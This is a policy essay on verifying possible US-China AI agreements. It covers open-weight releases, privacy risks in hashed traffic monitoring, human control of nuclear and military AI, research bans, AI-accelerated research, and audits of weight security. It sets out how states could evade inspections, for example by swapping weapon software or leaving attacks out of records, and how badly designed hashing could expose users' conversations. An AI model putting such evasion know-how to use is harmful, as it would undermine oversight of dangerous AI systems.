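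According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. If that gap persists and the open releases continue, an American promise to withhold a model because of its hacking skills would delay public access to such skills by about half a year, until people could download a similar model from another developer.

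Beijing has not decided how tightly to restrict open-weight models. In a July speech, Xi encouraged open source but also called for "security and controllability" (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The same month, the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights (Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*) and listed open-source risks among the subjects for the September talks (Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*).

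A complete ban on publishing models would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies use open models to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. China might more easily accept a ban on publishing models above an agreed level of hacking or biological skill. This would allow most releases, but the two governments would have to trust each other's tests and lower the permitted level if people found ways to add the missing skills after publication.

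### Traffic patterns and private conversations

The number and timing of the hashes show how much traffic a data centre handles and when it is busiest. A rival could spot a product launch, a national holiday or an outage in these figures, so they are grade 3 on the leak scale. The operators could hide the pattern by adding dummy data, which would need some extra storage.

Badly designed hashing could expose users' conversations. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time. If the device hashed each token separately and the rest of the message was predictable, a rival could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up each token of the answer. Hashing longer pieces of text makes this harder, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that one specialised chip could still recover ordinary text up to about seven tokens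 long by trying combinations for a month. It recommends sending at least ten tokens together, or covering about a hundred packets with each hash.

The declaring state also has to let the rival's equipment handle unencrypted traffic. The splitters are meant to show that only hashes leave that equipment, but if this protection failed, the rival could read all of that traffic, including questions from companies and government offices.

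Customers have reason to worry even if the equipment works perfectly. For as long as the agreement requires, operators would have to keep conversations they might otherwise have deleted. A German company's questions to an American model could still be in that archive a year later, and could be randomly selected for processing in a room of Chinese computers. Only a verdict would leave the room, but thieves, police and lawyers with court orders would seek access to the archive itself.

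## Which promises could none of these methods check?

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). A briefing transcript at the American Presidency Project shows that the two countries had never made this statement before. It was also an easy promise to make. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the promise didn't come from any fear that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, as Free Malaysia Today reported in *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

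Neither side could check a promise about what the other will decide. Inspectors can measure chips, power cables and files, but a decision leaves hardly any trace outside the room where it is made.

After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi, but gave two versions of it in one interview. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement but says Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

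### What counts as human control?

Since 2012, the US Defense Department has considered a human "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve each attack. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists pledges of human control from seven nuclear-armed states. It reports no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

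The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes this from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command, such as in early warning. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a fully automated system that analyzes satellite and radar data and sends the president a confident recommendation. The president still decides, so the state has kept its promise, but the president knows only what the AI has reported. People also tend to defer to computers, a tendency called automation bias.

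In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains the same data as a real attack. Recognising the mistake required somebody who could consider information outside that data.

A more recent case suggests that human involvement may not prevent errors in conventional war either. On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, cite a Military Times investigation that blamed a targeting system for using old data, which still listed the site as a military compound. They argue that the people involved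 in effect deferred to the system. If so, the strike would have complied with a rule that required only human involvement.

### A change of software

The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, depending only on its software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed inspections, they could upload different software after the inspectors left. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds that autonomy may be just a setting on a remotely operated weapon. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

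The Center for Security and Emerging Technology was more hopeful in its report *AI Verification* (2021). It suggested that inspectors look for AI chips in a weapon, identify which functions the chips control, and take a hash of the approved software. This could work for a launch system that contains no AI chips, at least on the day of the visit. But the state would have to show its rival how its nuclear command system is wired, which could be more dangerous than revealing how to copy a model.

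Altmann proposes checking attacks afterwards:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and every command. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Software takes a hash of each record and adds the time. The station immediately sends its hash to the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
3. An international body collects the hashes during regular inspections.
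4. Months later, it asks for the records of some attacks, which it picks at random or because they look suspicious, and checks them against the hashes.

A system for recording attacks could show that an operator gave a command, but not that the operator thought about it. If an operator approved 100 targets in ten minutes, an average of six seconds each, the records would still be genuine. Armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks, though the full system still needs development and testing.

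A state could also leave an attack out of its records. Kallenborn suggests looking for other clues, such as reactions too fast for a human, or a crashed drone with no means of receiving commands. These clues are less useful for advanced military drones, which may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

The larger problem for the United States and China is that there are no attacks on each other to examine, because they are not at war. Either could keep honest records for years and then change the software on the first day of a war.

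### Doctrine, exercises and conversations

Some milder measures can provide partial assurance before a war.

| Measure | What it can show | What a state could still hide | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Which decisions officers are supposed to make | Secret orders and different software | Only what the state chooses to publish |
| Observed exercises | That people approved the attacks that day | Other settings for wartime | Tactics and reaction times |
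| Exchanges between officers | How each side understands "human control" | Anything the officers have orders not to discuss | How the other side organises command |

Published doctrine is better evidence than a president's remark because armed forces train people to follow it. A state with a secret second doctrine would have to teach that one too, so more people would know about the deception. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) found the official positions of China, India and the United States on AI in nuclear systems so unclear that it had to rely heavily on technical and media reports.

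Exercises have a precedent in Europe, where states have long let foreign observers watch military manoeuvres. Conversations between officers might be the most useful of the three, because governments don't yet agree on what human control means, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) notes. American and Chinese officers could work through the 1979 false alarm and explain who in their own system would have noticed the mistake. Their answers would be hard to check, but a country with no good answer might at least discover a weakness in its own system.

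Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, would replace the promise of human control with a safety target, such as keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million a year. Suppose a warning system reports a false attack once in ten years, backup systems miss the error once in 1,000 times, and officers miss it once in 1,000. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in ten million. If the officers come to trust the system and miss one error in 50, the risk is twenty times as high, even though the number of humans in the loop hasn't changed.

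This would be a better goal than human presence alone. But to check it, a rival would need the failure rates of the other side's warning system, which are closely guarded. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to estimate the risk with confidence.

### Research that fits on a few chips

Two states might also promise not to research certain topics, such as ways for AI to improve itself without human help. Each would then have to check that nobody in the other state was doing the forbidden research, which may need only a few people and a small number of chips.

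In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. They trained their largest version on eight chips in three and a half days, using about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. A single chip with the speed and utilisation assumed earlier could perform that many operations in 16 hours, and neither satellites nor power meters would detect it.

Outsiders can sometimes detect secret research by noticing that scientists have stopped publishing on a topic. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a lack of publications from them is much weaker evidence of a secret project.

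Inspectors could interview researchers or read their experiment logs. Interviews need no new technology, but a small, loyal team could hide a project from them. The logs would be better evidence, but they contain the ideas that make one laboratory's models better than another's, so they are grade 4 on the leak scale.

### Would fewer chips slow AI researchers?

AI systems now do part of the research, so inspectors might also be able to monitor the computing power those systems use. If the systems need a lot of it, a limit might restrain them even if nobody can check what they are studying.

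METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled gives some reason for doubt. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, less than a year away.

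AI agents doing research could themselves run on very little hardware. If a chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each agent uses 50, ten thousand agents need only 250 chips.

But the agents also have to test their ideas, and METR's finding doesn't show how they would manage with fewer chips, because Anthropic had a large supply throughout the period. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, considers a case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. In that case, faster coding could raise total output only to a fixed ceiling.

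The same reasoning applies to experiments. Suppose they take up 30% of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of its original time, so research goes 2.7 times as fast. If a treaty halves the number of chips and experiments take twice as long, the project takes 0.67 of its original time, and research goes only 1.5 times as fast. The treaty has slowed research by 45%, compared with 23% if AI weren't helping.

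A limit on a country's total compute could matter more as AI takes over the parts of research other than running experiments. This assumes experiments will still need as many chips, but AI may find ways to learn as much from smaller ones. A limit on individual training runs would do much less, because it wouldn't restrict small experiments.

The states could instead promise to keep AI from speeding up research beyond an agreed rate. METR's work shows how hard this would be to judge, even with a company's cooperation. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica reports that METR's estimate still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

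Anthropic was unsure how much AI was speeding up its own research. In August, it told the public that AI was making the research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A state that promised to keep the speedup below twofold could therefore break its promise without knowing it, or dishonestly choose the analysis that best suited it.

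### A promise to guard the weights

Both states have reason to want the other's most dangerous models kept safe from criminals and terrorists. Each could promise that its laboratories will protect their model weights to an agreed standard. But each government is also among those most likely to steal the other's models, and inspecting the defences would help it plan the theft.

A third party could inspect the laboratories and report only whether they met the standard. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to stop the most capable states. The two governments could agree on a level and appoint auditors from countries they both trust.

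Nuclear security offers a precedent. At a government's request, the IAEA sends international experts to review how well the country protects its nuclear material, and their detailed findings stay confidential. The United States hosted such a mission in 2013 and China in 2017. However, these missions only give advice, and neither country had to prove anything to the other.

An audit can confirm that guards, locks and access rules were in place that day, but not that the laboratory will keep them, that no spare copy exists elsewhere, or that nobody has already stolen the weights. The auditors could also try to break in, but failed attempts are limited evidence. If 20 independent attempts fail, the chance of success on each could still have been as high as about 14%, with 95% confidence. A foreign intelligence agency would also have more time and probably more skill than the auditors.

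A pass is only a grade 1 answer on the leak scale, but the auditors' notes would amount to a list of ways to steal the model, so spies would have good reason to target the auditors. A published failure would show thieves which laboratory to attack. The auditors could give a laboratory time to fix its problems before reporting them, but a long delay would suggest something was wrong.

### Does competition move to what nobody measures?

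If an agreement limits only what inspectors can measure, states may compete harder on what it doesn't limit. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. Both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile. America's Minuteman III carried three, while earlier Minutemen had carried one.

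AI offers even more ways around a limit. If a treaty capped training runs, laboratories could move money and staff into improving algorithms. They could also let trained models reason for longer before answering, which Daley notes can add abilities without another training run. The two governments might then know less about each other's progress than before, while telling the public that they had the danger under control.

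Adding promises that nobody can check wouldn't necessarily help. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. The best-known cautionary example is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

Defenders of partial limits can point to the 1963 test ban. Competition moved underground, where the treaty still allowed tests, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests there after 1963. But the treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, and radioactive fallout dropped sharply over the next few years. If the three countries had waited for a reliable way to check underground tests before banning any, the fallout would have continued for decades.

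A partial agreement can also be expanded later. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The START treaty of 1991 eventually closed the gap in SALT I by limiting warheads as well as launchers and letting inspectors inspect missiles to check how many warheads they carried.

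That took 19 years, which is far too slow for AI. States also cannot assume that the political will is going to develop. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

If a cap on large training runs shifts competition to better algorithms, it could increase the danger to everyone else, because better algorithms let people build a dangerous model with fewer chips, even in countries that never signed the agreement. Moving nuclear tests underground, by contrast, made them less harmful to everyone else. This risk is a strong argument against relying on a cap alone, but a much weaker one against a duty to report large training runs, since a laboratory that may continue as long as it gives notice has less reason to look for another route.
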